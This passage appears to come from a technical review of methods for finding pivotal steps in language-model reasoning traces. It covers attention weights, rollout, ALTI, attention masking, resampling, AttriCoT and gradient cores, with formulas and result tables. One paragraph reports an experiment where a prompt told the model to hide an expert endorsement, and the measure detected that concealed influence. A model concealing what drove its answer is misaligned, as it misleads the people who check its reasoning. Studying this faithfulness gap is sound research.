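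Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole model to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, but the model's attention weights differed less from the original's than those Jain and Wallace had found for single texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter then imposed various weights on a simple network that saw each word in isolation. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Weights imposed | Diabetes | Film reviews |
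|---|---|---|
| Equal | .404 | .863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | .699 | .888 |
| From the LSTM model's attention | .753 | .905 |
| From the model trained to attend elsewhere | .503 | .700 |

The simple network did better with the original attention weights than with weights it had learned itself, so the original weights carried information about which words mattered. The alternative weights did much worse on these two tasks, but they did as well as the originals on a fourth dataset, about anaemia.

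The reply weakens the argument from alternative weights but not the argument from correlations, which Wiegreffe and Pinter call convincing. The correlations are also more relevant to finding pivotal steps, which depends on whether ranking sentences by attention matches ranking them by effect. Under a bivariate normal distribution, a Kendall correlation of .30 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about .44, twice the .22 that Bogdan and colleagues found for receiver heads. Although the tasks are very different, and Jain and Wallace warn that their comparison measures are not ground truth either, the agreement they considered too weak to support explanations was stronger than the best available figure for sentences in a reasoning trace.

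Part of the dispute was about what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible account, which makes sense to a reader, from a faithful one, which describes what led the model to its output. Attention may well provide a plausible account, but calling a step pivotal requires a faithful one.

### What rollout assumes

Rollout multiplies attention matrices across layers to try to solve the problem of mixed vectors. It still leaves out the value vectors and the output projection. It also assumes that a token's content passes upwards in fixed proportions, which would be accurate only if every layer were linear. The feed-forward networks are nonlinear, and rollout skips them.

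It also assumes that attention and the residual stream contribute equally at every layer. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, tested this by splitting the output of each attention block into a part from other tokens and a part from the token itself. They included layer normalisation, which rescales each vector after the addition. With $\tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow \text{context}}$ for the part from other tokens and $\tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow i}$ for the token's own part, the mixing ratio is

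$$r_i = \frac{\|\tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow \text{context}}\|}{\|\tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow \text{context}}\| + \|\tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow i}\|}$$

| Method | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Rollout's rule | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Vector lengths, with residual stream and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Rollout's rule thus overstates the mixing by a factor of 2.5 to 3, and the error compounds across layers. If the ratios were shares of content, a token that kept 51.4% of its own content at each of BERT's 12 layers would have 0.03% left after the last layer, while one that kept 81.2% would have 8% left. Any other fixed share would also be wrong, because the measured ratio for single tokens in BERT ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%.

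Rollout's matrices contain no negative numbers, so it can't show a source counting against an output, as the plan does in the table above. The calculation also doesn't refer to any particular output. It would therefore give the same scores for why a model answered 19 as for why it didn't answer 20, even though a pivotal step is one that makes the difference between two such answers.

Rollout usually averages the heads of each layer, so a head that writes long vectors counts the same as one that writes almost nothing. Abnar and Zuidema did this for simplicity and caution that their methods rest on many simplifying assumptions.

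### Corrected edges

The simplest fix is to replace each weight with the length of the contribution. In the toy example, this cuts the aside's share from 50% to 5% and raises the computation's from 20% to 61%. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) tested this on a German-to-English translation model, where attention should show which German word each English word comes from. Earlier work had found that word alignments based on weights were noisy. Using lengths instead made the alignments more accurate.

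Length ignores direction, however. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, address this with a method called ALTI. It splits the output of the whole attention block into one vector per source, including the residual stream and normalisation, and scores each vector by how close it is to their sum. With $T_i(x_j)$ for the vector from source $j$, $\tilde{x}_i$ for the block's output and $\|\cdot\|_1$ for the sum of a vector's absolute coordinates, the score before rescaling is

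$$c_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; \|\tilde{x}_i\|_1 - \|\tilde{x}_i - T_i(x_j)\|_1\big)$$

This correction gives the computation 72% of the total when applied to the single head in the toy example, without the residual stream. The plan's share drops from 24% by length to 6% because its vector points partly away from the sum. ALTI then multiplies the corrected matrices across layers, as rollout does. Ferrando and colleagues found its explanations more faithful and more robust than those of gradient-based methods. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) extended ALTI to models that write a translation word by word, separating the original sentence's contribution to each new word from that of the translation so far. Word-by-word translation is closer to a reasoning trace than classification is. But ALTI still omits the feed-forward networks, and it measures closeness to a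 token's vector, not an effect on an answer.

Gradients can link attention weights to a particular output, since they measure how that output would respond to a change in each weight. TransAtt, which Hila Chefer and colleagues published in 2021, combines gradients with relevance scores passed back through all parts of the model, and drops negative values before averaging the heads. In Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's masking tests, covering the tokens that TransAtt scored highest lowered the probability of the predicted label by an average of 0.38. This places TransAtt between raw attention and their flow method, which uses gradient-weighted attention. Covering the lowest-scoring tokens, where a smaller drop is better, lowered the probability by 0.16 for rollout, 0.14 for raw attention, 0.10 for TransAtt and 0.07 for the flow method. However, a gradient describes only the effect of a very small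 change, and dropping negative values discards sources that count against the output.

Value zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), comes closest to an experiment. It sets one token's value vector to zero within a layer, leaves the attention weights unchanged, and measures how much the layer's output changes for every other token. It runs the complete layer, so the measurement includes the effect of the feed-forward network. It outperformed earlier methods in three kinds of evaluation, all on models without causal attention. For a trace of 144 sentences, zeroing each sentence at every layer would take about as much compute as 144 passes over the finished text, far less than resampling.

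Only some of these repairs have reached reasoning traces. Xu and colleagues multiply attention by gradients before pooling it into steps, and Kim and Park use the length of value vectors to rank tokens. None of the sentence graphs described so far has edges based on contribution lengths, ALTI or value zeroing. Adapting contribution lengths would be straightforward. With $R$ for the tokens of the reader, $S$ for those of the source and $h$ for the head, an edge could be

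$$N(R,S) = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{t \in R} \Big\| \sum_{k \in S} \sum_{h} \alpha_{tk}^{(h)} f^{(h)}(x_k) \Big\|$$

If the vectors are added before taking the length, contributions from different heads or tokens can cancel. In the toy example with two heads, the computation's edge to the check falls from 1.3 to 0.5. The corrected edges would still need to be compared with resampling effects, because measuring contributions more accurately within a layer doesn't guarantee a better ranking of sentences.

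### Attention without effect, and effect without attention

Several studies from 2026 compared attention with the results of interventions. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained small two-layer models on a problem from number theory. Each model reads a sequence of 128 numbers that describes an elliptic curve and predicts whether the curve has rank 0 or rank 1 (roughly, whether its equation has finitely or infinitely many solutions in fractions). The numbers at prime positions determine all the others. The models were over 98% accurate, and 198 of the 200 first-layer heads in 50 models attended more to prime positions than to other positions.

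Konda tested which positions mattered by copying the internal vector at one position from a run on a rank-0 curve into a run on a rank-1 curve and measuring how far the prediction moved towards rank 0. A full switch would score 1. The table shows the average effect over 200 pairs of curves in one model, alongside the attention from one of its first-layer heads.

| Position | Effect | Attention |
|---|---|---|
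| 31 | .034 | under .01 |
| 13 | .031 | .095 |
| 7 | .018 | .069 |
| 47 | .018 | under .01 |
| 11 | under .01 | .101 |

The position with the largest effect received under 0.01 of this head's attention, while position 11 received the most attention in the table and had almost no effect. We could use the attention weights to identify the primes as a group, but not to tell which primes mattered most.

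The contrast is somewhat weaker than it looks in the table. Evenly spread attention would give each position a weight of about 0.008, so position 31 may not have been neglected, and other heads may attend to it more. The intervention results are also puzzling. Konda found that the model's most informative neuron weights each prime $p$ almost exactly in proportion to $\log(p)/p$, a formula known from number theory. By that formula, position 11 should count about twice as much as position 31.

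In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) studied latent reasoning models, which reason in a few internal vectors, called thoughts, instead of written text. They trained versions of GPT-2 small on a task that requires following links in a graph. These included two existing designs, Coconut and CODI, and a control, the pause-token model, whose thoughts are fixed, learned tokens. The researchers measured how much the token just before the answer attended to the thoughts, and also tested the models with the thoughts removed.

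| Model | Attention to thoughts | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Little | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| CODI | Little | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Coconut, altered training schedule | Substantial | 96.0% | 91.8% |
| Pause tokens | Substantial | 95.4% | 95.6% |

The pause-token model attended to its thoughts but did just as well without them. Even models with no training in latent reasoning gave considerable attention to thoughts the researchers inserted. On arithmetic problems, all the models attended to their thoughts, but removing the thoughts lowered Coconut's accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7% and raised the accuracy of the version with the altered schedule from 30.8% to 39.1%.

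Removing thoughts may understate their influence, because a model can solve the problem another way. Aswal and colleagues therefore also copied thoughts from one run into another. On the graph task, this restored almost none of the original behaviour, which supports the view that the thoughts had little influence there. In the table, both models that gave little attention to their thoughts lost almost nothing without them, so low attention was a better guide to influence than high attention.

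Attention can also be nearly the same when the outcomes differ. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested a model that was instructed not to use a certain word. Where the pull towards the word was strong, the forbidden word in the instruction received 0.011 of the attention when the model used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over heads and layers, which could hide a difference in a few important heads. But a graph built from such averages would look nearly identical for a success and a failure.

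### The case for attention

Information passes from earlier tokens to later ones only through attention. If a sentence received no weight from any later token, it could directly affect only the next token, which the model predicts from the sentence's last token. Weights are never exactly zero, but a small weight limits how much a vector of ordinary length can contribute. Low attention weights can therefore help rule out direct influence, provided the analyst checks for unusually long vectors and for small contributions that add up over many heads and tokens.

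The BERT measurements also suggest that plain weights are a fair approximation for many tokens. For tokens other than separators and punctuation, the length of a vector had almost no relation to its weight, so the errors in the weights were mostly random rather than systematic. Reasoning models may differ, especially those with many attention sinks in the middle of a trace.

Some heads are much more informative than the average. The best head in *ATTNPO* picked out steps whose removal harmed the final solution, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's simple network did better with another model's attention than with its own. Averaging over all heads, as the studies of latent thoughts and forbidden words did, is a weak version of the method.

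The other advantage of attention weights is that they take only a single pass to compute. That pass also computes the value vectors, so an analyst can correct the edges for vector length and cancellation without running the model again.

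## Testing the graph by masking attention to a sentence

An experimenter can test whether later text depends on a sentence by cutting the sentence's edges and seeing which predictions change. Bogdan and colleagues use attention suppression, which leaves the sentence in the trace but stops every later token from attending to it. The results form a second graph over the same sentences, in which each edge is a measured effect instead of an attention weight.

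### The procedure

Before a head computes its attention weights, it computes a score for every pair of tokens, $q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$. Setting a score to minus infinity makes its exponential zero, so the weight is zero too. The procedure for a finished trace is as follows.

1. Run the model over the question and the trace, and store its next-token probabilities at every position.
2. Choose a sentence $S$. In all layers and heads, set the scores from every later token to the tokens of $S$ to minus infinity.
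3. Run the model again over exactly the same text.
4. At each later token $t$, compute the KL divergence $D_t$ between the masked and the stored probabilities.
5. For each later sentence $R$, average the logarithms of these divergences over its tokens.
6. Repeat from step 2 for the next sentence.

The effect of $S$ on $R$ is then

$$E(S \to R) = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{t \in R} \log D_t$$

One masked pass gives the effect of $S$ on all later sentences. A trace of 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens needs 145 passes, or about 610,000 tokens, compared with about 30 million for resampling. The model can also process existing text in parallel, but it has to write rollouts one token at a time.

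Averaging logarithms gives more weight to small changes at many tokens than to a large change at one. Suppose masking changes one token of a ten-token sentence by 1 and the other nine by 0.001. In a second ten-token sentence, it changes every token by 0.01. The plain average is ten times higher for the first sentence, but the average logarithm is higher for the second. If the one token is the digit that a calculation depends on, averaging logarithms hides the effect.

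### Edges that measure an effect

The masking matrix has the same shape as the attention matrix, but its rows don't have to sum to 1. A sentence that depends on nothing earlier has a row of low values, whereas an attention head's weights must still sum to 1. The analyst also doesn't have to choose heads, because the mask covers all of them. Average logarithms can be negative, so the analyst has to convert them back to positive numbers before computing PageRank or flow on this graph.

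Distance also distorts this graph. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), which studies how a model reasons about its opponent in repeated games, notes that masking a sentence naturally affects nearby sentences more. It therefore divides each pair's divergence by the average for all pairs the same distance apart in the same round of the game, and counts two sentences as linked if the result is at least 8.

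This correction rules out some long-range links. A value can exceed eight times the average of a group that includes it only if the group has more than eight members. In a round of 60 sentences, there are at most seven pairs at each distance above 52 sentences, so the first sentence can never have a link to any of the last seven. A plan at the start of the reasoning could not have a link to the conclusion, however strong its effect.

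A masking edge also measures an effect on the words of the later sentence, which may have little to do with the answer. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) builds a graph more closely tied to the answer by changing the internal state of one step and measuring how far the model's predictions for the correct answer move at a later step. It divides written reasoning into at most six steps, so its graphs are much coarser than a graph of sentences.

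### Fixed text and fresh text

Bogdan and colleagues keep the text of the trace fixed when they mask a sentence, which measures the sentence's direct effect. Masking the sentence and having the model regenerate the rest of the trace measures its total effect. Dong and colleagues used this second method when they masked high-throughput tokens.

In the toy trace about 15% of 80, masking the plan with the text fixed would probably not change the answer, because the model can still copy the 12 from "0.15 × 80 = 12". If the model writes the computation again without access to the plan, it may use another method and make a mistake. The fixed-text test misses this effect because it keeps the computation that the model wrote with access to the plan.

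*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a fixed-text test can miss. To make answers depend on the written reasoning, they let the model reason normally and then blocked the answer's attention to the question, except for the answer options. In Llama-3.1-8B without further training, accuracy on 500 school science questions from ARC-Easy was 93.4% with the mask and 92.2% without it. On the harder ARC-Challenge, it was 84.4% with the mask and 86.2% without. The question matters to the answer, but by the time the model answered, the reasoning already contained what it needed from the question.

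The words are not the only place where influence can survive. With $z$ for the question, $h_X$ for the model's internal vectors at the reasoning tokens and $y$ for the answer, Wang and colleagues prove that under their mask

$$p(y \mid z, h_X) = p(y \mid h_X)$$

The question can affect the answer only through the reasoning vectors. But the model computed those vectors while it could still attend to the question, so they may contain information that the written words do not. The proposition guarantees only that there is no direct attention path from the question to the answer.

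Attention suppression blocks more than a single edge of the attention graph, because it stops all later tokens from attending to the masked sentence. The model recomputes the vectors of the sentences in between without access to the masked sentence, so only their words can still carry its influence. Bogdan and colleagues describe the result as a direct effect, but it also includes influence that would normally pass through those vectors. Testing a single edge would require blocking only the later sentence's attention to the earlier one.

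An experiment that has the model write fresh text needs an unmasked control, which Dong and colleagues' test lacked. The result also depends on where the mask starts. If it starts right after sentence 13 of the base-16 trace, the model can still read sentence 12 and may propose the decimal conversion again. The test then resembles resampling without the filter for meaning, in which a sentence the model would have written anyway appears unimportant. The model also has to write many continuations for each sentence, which removes most of the computation the test would save over resampling.

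### Agreement with resampling

Masking could produce large changes unrelated to how the model reasons, so Bogdan and colleagues compared the masking matrix with the matrix of resampling effects between sentences. The two correlated positively in 19 of 20 traces, with a mean Spearman correlation of .20 (95% confidence interval .12 to .27). For pairs of sentences fewer than five apart, the mean was .34 (.27 to .40).

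They suggest that the correlation is higher at short range because resampling measures total effects, and nearby sentences have less text between them for indirect effects to pass through. Distance alone could also explain the higher correlation. If both effects are strongest for adjacent sentences and weaken over the next few, the two matrices will correlate even if neither identifies which sentence matters. Comparing only pairs at the same distance would separate the two explanations.

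The measures also differ when a sentence makes a later one less likely. The resampling effect is then negative, but a divergence has no sign. Unless the analyst takes absolute values, a strong negative effect ranks at the bottom of the resampling matrix and near the top of the divergence matrix.

The agreement of .20 between masking and resampling is no better than the .22 between receiver-head scores and resampling, although the first figure compares rankings of sentence pairs and the second compares rankings of single sentences. Masking does intervene on the model, but this comparison gives little reason to use it in place of resampling to save compute.

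The links found by masking don't closely match the written argument either. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) label how the steps of a trace relate to one another, for example when one step carries out a plan or contradicts an earlier result. They annotated 31 traces by hand and used language models to annotate 1,260 more. When they applied Bogdan and colleagues' masking method to QwQ-32B on AIME problems, it did not predict the annotated links statistically significantly better than choosing the nearest earlier steps did. This doesn't prove the masking links wrong, because a model may not depend on the steps that a reader would cite as its reasons. But a masking score without a correction for distance would tend to choose the nearest steps too.

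### Five links in the base-16 trace

In the trace about 66666, Bogdan and colleagues single out five links that are local peaks in the masking matrix.

| Link | Earlier sentence | Later sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 43 | Proposes checking the answer of 20 | States that the conversion gives 19 |
| 43 to 65 | States that the conversion gives 19 | Asks why the two answers differ |
| 12 to 66 | Proposes checking the answer of 20 | Suggests that leading zeros don't count |
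| 32 to 46 | Finishes the sum, 419,430 | Proposes checking the calculations |
| 32 to 59 | Finishes the sum, 419,430 | Accepts the repeated calculation |

The first three links follow a self-correction in which the model expresses doubt about its first answer, gets a different one, points out the conflict and explains it. The other two connect a calculation to the decision to check it and to the result of the check.

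Resampling had shown that most continuations from sentence 12 still failed and that sentence 13 turned the trace toward the correct answer. The masking links show that sentence 12 also matters later. It mentions a leading zero that might affect the count, and 54 sentences later the model uses that idea to explain why 20 was wrong. The model had still not settled on an answer, since it returns to 20 bits in sentence 68 and considers which answer is correct in sentence 71.

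None of the five links starts at sentence 13. This is expected in a fixed-text test, because sentence 14 adopts the proposal and sentence 15 begins the conversion. By the time the model reaches sentence 19, the text contains the whole calculation, so the model no longer needs the proposal to do it. An analyst who looked only for the strongest long-range masking links would therefore miss sentence 13, the turning point.

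The five links plausibly explain one trace, but they are weak evidence for the method. The published transcript has 74 sentences, which make 2,701 pairs, and some peaks in a matrix that large will fit a reasonable explanation by chance. A stronger test of the link from sentence 12 to sentence 66 would mask attention to sentence 12, regenerate the trace from sentence 66 many times, and count how many of the new versions still mention leading zeros.

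### Unfamiliar inputs and disturbed sinks

Models aren't trained on text with masked sentences, so masking one may change the predictions because the input is unusual, even if the missing content was unimportant. For example, with sentence 13 masked, sentence 14 still reads "Let's try that approach", but the model can't attend to the sentence that identifies the approach. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Masking an unrelated sentence of similar length at a similar distance would show how much masking itself changes the predictions.

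Attention sinks can make the problem much worse. If a token gave the masked sentence a total weight of $m$, the remaining weights in the first layer become

$$\alpha'_{tj} = \frac{\alpha_{tj}}{1-m}$$

so that they again sum to 1. In later layers, the scores change as well. Suppose a head has nothing to do and gives 0.9 of its attention to a sink inside the masked sentence. Without the sink, its other weights grow tenfold, and the head adds content that it would normally have kept almost entirely out of the residual stream. The sentence then appears to affect everything after it, although no later text used what it said.

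One check is to mask the rest of the sentence but leave the sink visible. Another is value zeroing, which leaves the attention weights in that layer unchanged. A sentence whose effect disappears in both checks probably mattered only because it contained a sink.

Deleting the sentence avoids leaving hidden text in the input but changes the input in other ways. Wang and colleagues compared masking the question with deleting it, using a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they had trained to rely on its reasoning. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 86.8% when they masked the question and 85.6% when they deleted it before the model answered. The difference is small, but deletion makes the model recompute its reasoning vectors without the question, so the two methods can give different results even if they work equally well.

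### Redundancy and self-repair

Masking one sentence can't show its contribution if the same information is available to the model elsewhere, as with the two decimal conversions in the base-16 trace.

*CASE* gives a clear example at a larger scale. Wang and colleagues replaced the whole reasoning text with dots and counted how often Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer on ARC-Easy. This changed only 4.2% of answers when the question was visible, but 61.0% when the question was masked. Masking the question alone had not lowered accuracy, so testing the question and the reasoning separately would have made both seem nearly irrelevant.

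Self-repair is a related problem, in which the rest of the model takes over the function of the removed part. If the text is held fixed, heads in later layers may draw the missing information from other tokens. If the model generates new text, it can also derive the result again. Bogdan and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why removing 128 attention heads had no significant effect in their experiment. Their traces sometimes exceed 10,000 tokens, which gives the model many chances to correct errors and compensate.

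Masking sentences in pairs can detect some of this. With $L(\cdot)$ for the drop in the log probability of a later sentence when the sentences in brackets are masked, the interaction between two sentences is

$$I(S_1, S_2) = L(S_1, S_2) - L(S_1) - L(S_2)$$

In the toy trace, suppose that masking the computation or the check alone lowers the log probability of the answer by 0.01, while masking both lowers it by 2.29. The interaction is 2.29 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 2.27, almost the whole effect. If the answer instead needs two sentences together, such as a formula and the number that goes into it, masking either one may lower the log probability as much as masking both. The full effect is then attributed to each sentence, and the interaction is negative.

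A trace of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs of sentences and 487,344 groups of three. An analyst could limit testing to pairs that look like duplicates, such as sentences that state the same number. This would find repeated results but miss two different arguments for the same conclusion.

### Noise in the yardstick

Repeating a masked pass gives practically the same numbers, but resampling effects are estimated from a limited number of rollouts. If a later sentence appears in 30% of rollouts, and there are 100 rollouts with the earlier sentence and 50 with a different one in its place, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 0.08. In the trace about page numbers, one of the links that Bogdan and colleagues describe as sizeable is only 0.06. Many of the thousands of other pairs probably have effects closer to zero, so chance determines much of their ranking.

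Noise lowers correlations in a predictable way. A measure's reliability is the share of its variation that isn't noise. With $\rho_m$ and $\rho_r$ for the reliabilities of masking and resampling, the observed correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho_m \, \rho_r}$$

If masking has almost no noise, even a perfect match would produce a correlation of only $\sqrt{\rho_r}$, the noise ceiling. Bogdan and colleagues call their correlations substantial given the noise in resampling, but they don't estimate this ceiling.

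Their rollouts would be enough for an estimate. The analyst would split the rollouts at each position into two random halves, compute the full matrix of effects from each half, and correlate the two matrices within each trace. If the correlation between the halves is $r_h$, the reliability of the full set is

$$\rho_r = \frac{2 r_h}{1 + r_h}$$

| Correlation between halves | Reliability | Noise ceiling | True correlation if .20 is observed |
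|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | .18 | .43 | .47 |
| .60 | .75 | .87 | .23 |

These formulas hold for ordinary correlations but only approximately for rank correlations. Still, the .20 could mean moderate agreement or very little, depending on the ceiling. The same applies to the .22 for receiver heads, since it relies on the same rollouts.

Splitting the rollouts doesn't reveal errors that both halves share. If the embedding model treats two calculations with different digits as the same sentence, it will do so in both halves, and the error will look like reliable signal. The ceiling also applies to a perfect measure of total effects, so a perfect measure of direct effects could fall well short of it.

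### AttriCoT

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, propose a method called AttriCoT that also keeps the text fixed. It deletes parts of the question or trace instead of masking them, so it needs only the model's output probabilities. And whereas the KL divergence covers every word the model might have written, AttriCoT looks only at the words it did write. With $y_t$ for a later step, the quantity of interest is the average log probability of its tokens, $\ell_t$, which AttriCoT models as

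$$\ell_t = \gamma_t + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau t} \, \mathbb{1}[\tau \text{ is present}]$$

The sum runs over the parts of the question as well as the earlier steps. The coefficient $\beta_{\tau t}$ is the importance of part $\tau$ for step $t$, and it is negative if $\tau$ made the step less likely.

In the default version, which removes one part at a time, this model is simpler than it looks. Each later step has exactly as many unknown coefficients as there are distinct measurements, so the regression fits perfectly and gives

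$$\beta_{\tau t} = \ell_t(\text{full text}) - \ell_t(\text{text without } \tau)$$

A part's importance is the drop in log probability when it is removed. A second version also removes randomly chosen pairs, which takes twice as much computation. Its equation only adds up the effects of single parts, so it still can't represent two steps that matter only together.

Wei and colleagues compared methods by ranking the earlier parts for each later step, deleting up to the top 20% of them, and measuring how far the step's log probability fell. The table gives the area under the resulting curve on GSM8K, where higher is better. The two KL rows are for an adaptation of Bogdan and colleagues' method that deletes parts instead of masking attention to them.

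| Method | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| AttriCoT with pairs | 232.4 | 218.6 | 139.7 | 168.0 |
| KL without logarithm | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| KL with logarithm | 183.3 | 169.5 | 116.1 | 98.5 |
| Attention removed in one layer | 107.1 | 87.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |

AttriCoT beats the better KL version by 3% to 19%. Its lead on MATH-500 is 10% to 17%. But on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the two are within 4% of each other, and KL is slightly ahead for Qwen3-8B.

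The test's design favours AttriCoT. After one deletion, it measures the same drop in log probability that AttriCoT uses to rank the parts, so no other ranking can do better at that point. KL also gives a high score to a part whose removal makes the step more likely, which lowers its result on this test. The results show that AttriCoT is better at predicting this drop, but Wei and colleagues didn't have the models write anything new, so the results don't show whether it is also better at finding the steps that change the answer.

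The other rows are more informative about masking. KL without the logarithm did better than KL with it in all four models, most clearly in Qwen3-8B. The Bogdan paper describes the logarithm, but its code leaves it out, according to Wei and colleagues, so anyone who repeats the analysis should check both versions. The last row comes from a shortcut that removes attention in one layer and then runs only a small part of the network on the result, instead of the whole model. The shortcut did much worse than full passes, even though Wei and colleagues chose the best layer for each model.

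AttriCoT's scores have the same recency bias as receiver-head scores. A step's influence falls steeply over the next few steps and then levels off, so average influence rises towards the end of many traces. Wei and colleagues treat this rise as an artefact. The shared bias could explain part of the .19 correlation between receiver-head scores and masking effects.

### Removing steps in larger models

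The models in these comparisons have 8 to 14 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues' test on QwQ-32B extends masking to a larger one. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, work with models of up to 30 billion parameters and remove steps in groups. For each step, a language model first identifies the smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows. They then compare the model's predictions in three contexts: all earlier steps, only the supporting steps, and no earlier steps. With $q$ for the question, $a_{<i}$ for all steps before step $i$ and $\sigma_i$ for its supporting steps, they add up two divergences over the tokens of step $i$:

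$$D_1 = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p_t(\cdot \mid q, a_{<i}) \,\|\, p_t(\cdot \mid q, \sigma_i)\big]$$

$$D_2 = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p_t(\cdot \mid q, \sigma_i) \,\|\, p_t(\cdot \mid q)\big]$$

The share $D_1/(D_1+D_2)$ is the part of the step's dependence on earlier text that its supporting steps don't explain. If two steps outside the supporting set are duplicates, masking only one can have little effect because the other remains. Removing all the steps outside the set at once avoids this problem.

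For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on MATH problems, this share averaged 18% over whole responses and 3% for the final answer. The prompt made a low figure for the answer easier to achieve, because it had the model end each step with a stated result that the answer could repeat. When Liu and colleagues let the model choose its own format, the shares rose to 28% and 9%.

The measure does respond to hidden influences. In one experiment, the prompt included the model's own earlier answer, a claim that an expert endorsed it, and an instruction not to mention this. The unexplained share for the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH and from 2.9% to 6.2% on a set of harder problems.

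They also removed every step that had no path to the answer in the graph of supporting steps, then had the models answer again. Accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten model-dataset combinations. Like the other removal experiments, this one tests only which parts of the finished text the models need to reach the answer.

These results don't necessarily contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that masked links don't follow the written argument, because the two studies test different things. Liu and colleagues test whether a whole set of supporting steps is enough to predict the next one, while Lee and colleagues test whether the strongest single effects match particular links. Liu and colleagues also asked for 3 to 10 large steps, whereas QwQ-32B's traces on AIME average 456 small ones, with far more repetition and many more candidates for each link.

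## Gradients, probes and attribution graphs as alternatives

When researchers run a model over a finished trace to get attention weights, they can also take gradients or read the internal vectors at every layer. Several recent studies use these to look for important or faulty steps. The studies measure different things, and only one compares its scores directly with attention.

### Gradients as edges

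In *Reasoning Models Know What’s Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) build a step-by-step matrix like that of a sentence attention graph, but fill it with gradients. With $p_t$ for the probability of token $t$ in a later step $s_j$, and $E_{s_i}$ for the input vectors of an earlier step's tokens, the influence of $s_i$ on $s_j$ is

$$I(s_i, s_j) = \left\| \frac{\partial \sum_{t \in s_j} p_t}{\partial E_{s_i}} \right\|_F$$

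The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score measures how strongly the predictions for the later step would respond to a tiny change in the earlier one. One backward pass through the model gives the influence of every earlier step on $s_j$.

A gradient accounts for value vectors, feed-forward networks and later layers, which an attention weight leaves out. But the slope of a token's probability $p$ with respect to its logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. A number that the model copies with near certainty therefore adds little to the gradient score, even if it could only have come from the earlier step. The score also has no sign, and longer steps tend to score higher because they have more entries to add up.

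*Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) uses integrated gradients, which add up gradients at several points between a neutral input and the real one. It sums the absolute attribution values of the tokens in a step and divides by the square root of the step's length. If every token had the same value, a 40-token step would score 2.8 times as high as a 5-token step, compared with eight times as high under a plain sum. The opening steps set up the problem, but their signed total is often negative, so using absolute values keeps them from scoring too low.

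### From the matrix to a core

Nikankin and colleagues use the matrix to find a core, a small set of steps from which the model can still reach the correct answer. They tested five reasoning models on two sets of math problems, MATH-500 and HARP, and kept only correct traces on problems the model could rarely solve without reasoning.

They then deleted every step that states the answer or is enough by itself to produce it, and dropped the trace if the remaining steps no longer supported the answer. This left 114 of 262 traces for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500, so the results exclude traces that depend on the deleted steps. Finally, they cut each remaining trace to its sufficient prefix, the shortest opening stretch that supports the answer.

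A shortened text $T$ has to pass two tests. The first is sufficiency, which requires at least four of five forced answers to be correct. The second is attainability, which requires the text to be reasonably probable for the model. It uses perplexity (PPL), which is higher when the model finds a text more surprising. With $o$ for the full trace and $a$ for a bare statement of the correct answer, attainability is

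$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(T) - \mathrm{PPL}(o)}{\mathrm{PPL}(a) - \mathrm{PPL}(o)}$$

and must be at least 0.8. If the full trace has a perplexity of 2 and the bare answer 12, the shortened text can have a perplexity of at most 4.

The search begins at the last step of the prefix and works backwards. For each selected step, it adds the most influential earlier steps until they account for a set share of the total influence on that step. It uses the lowest share, from 10% to 100%, at which the selected text passes both tests.

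The toy trace about 15% of 80 illustrates this if we use its attention weights in place of gradients and leave out the question. At a share of 50%, the answer links only to the computation, and the computation links to the plan. At 80%, the answer also links to the check, which links to the aside.

The second stage tries to delete the selected steps one at a time, starting with those that have the least average influence on later steps. It makes a deletion permanent if the text still passes both tests, and stops when no single step can be removed.

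### A strong random baseline

For comparison, Nikankin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, select and rank the steps based on their text. In a third version, they skipped the selection stage and tried deletions in random order. The table gives the average core size as a percentage of the sufficient prefix; smaller is better.

| Model | HARP: gradients | HARP: random | HARP: judge | MATH-500: gradients | MATH-500: random | MATH-500: judge |
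|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23.0 | 26.2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 33.4 | 42.5 |
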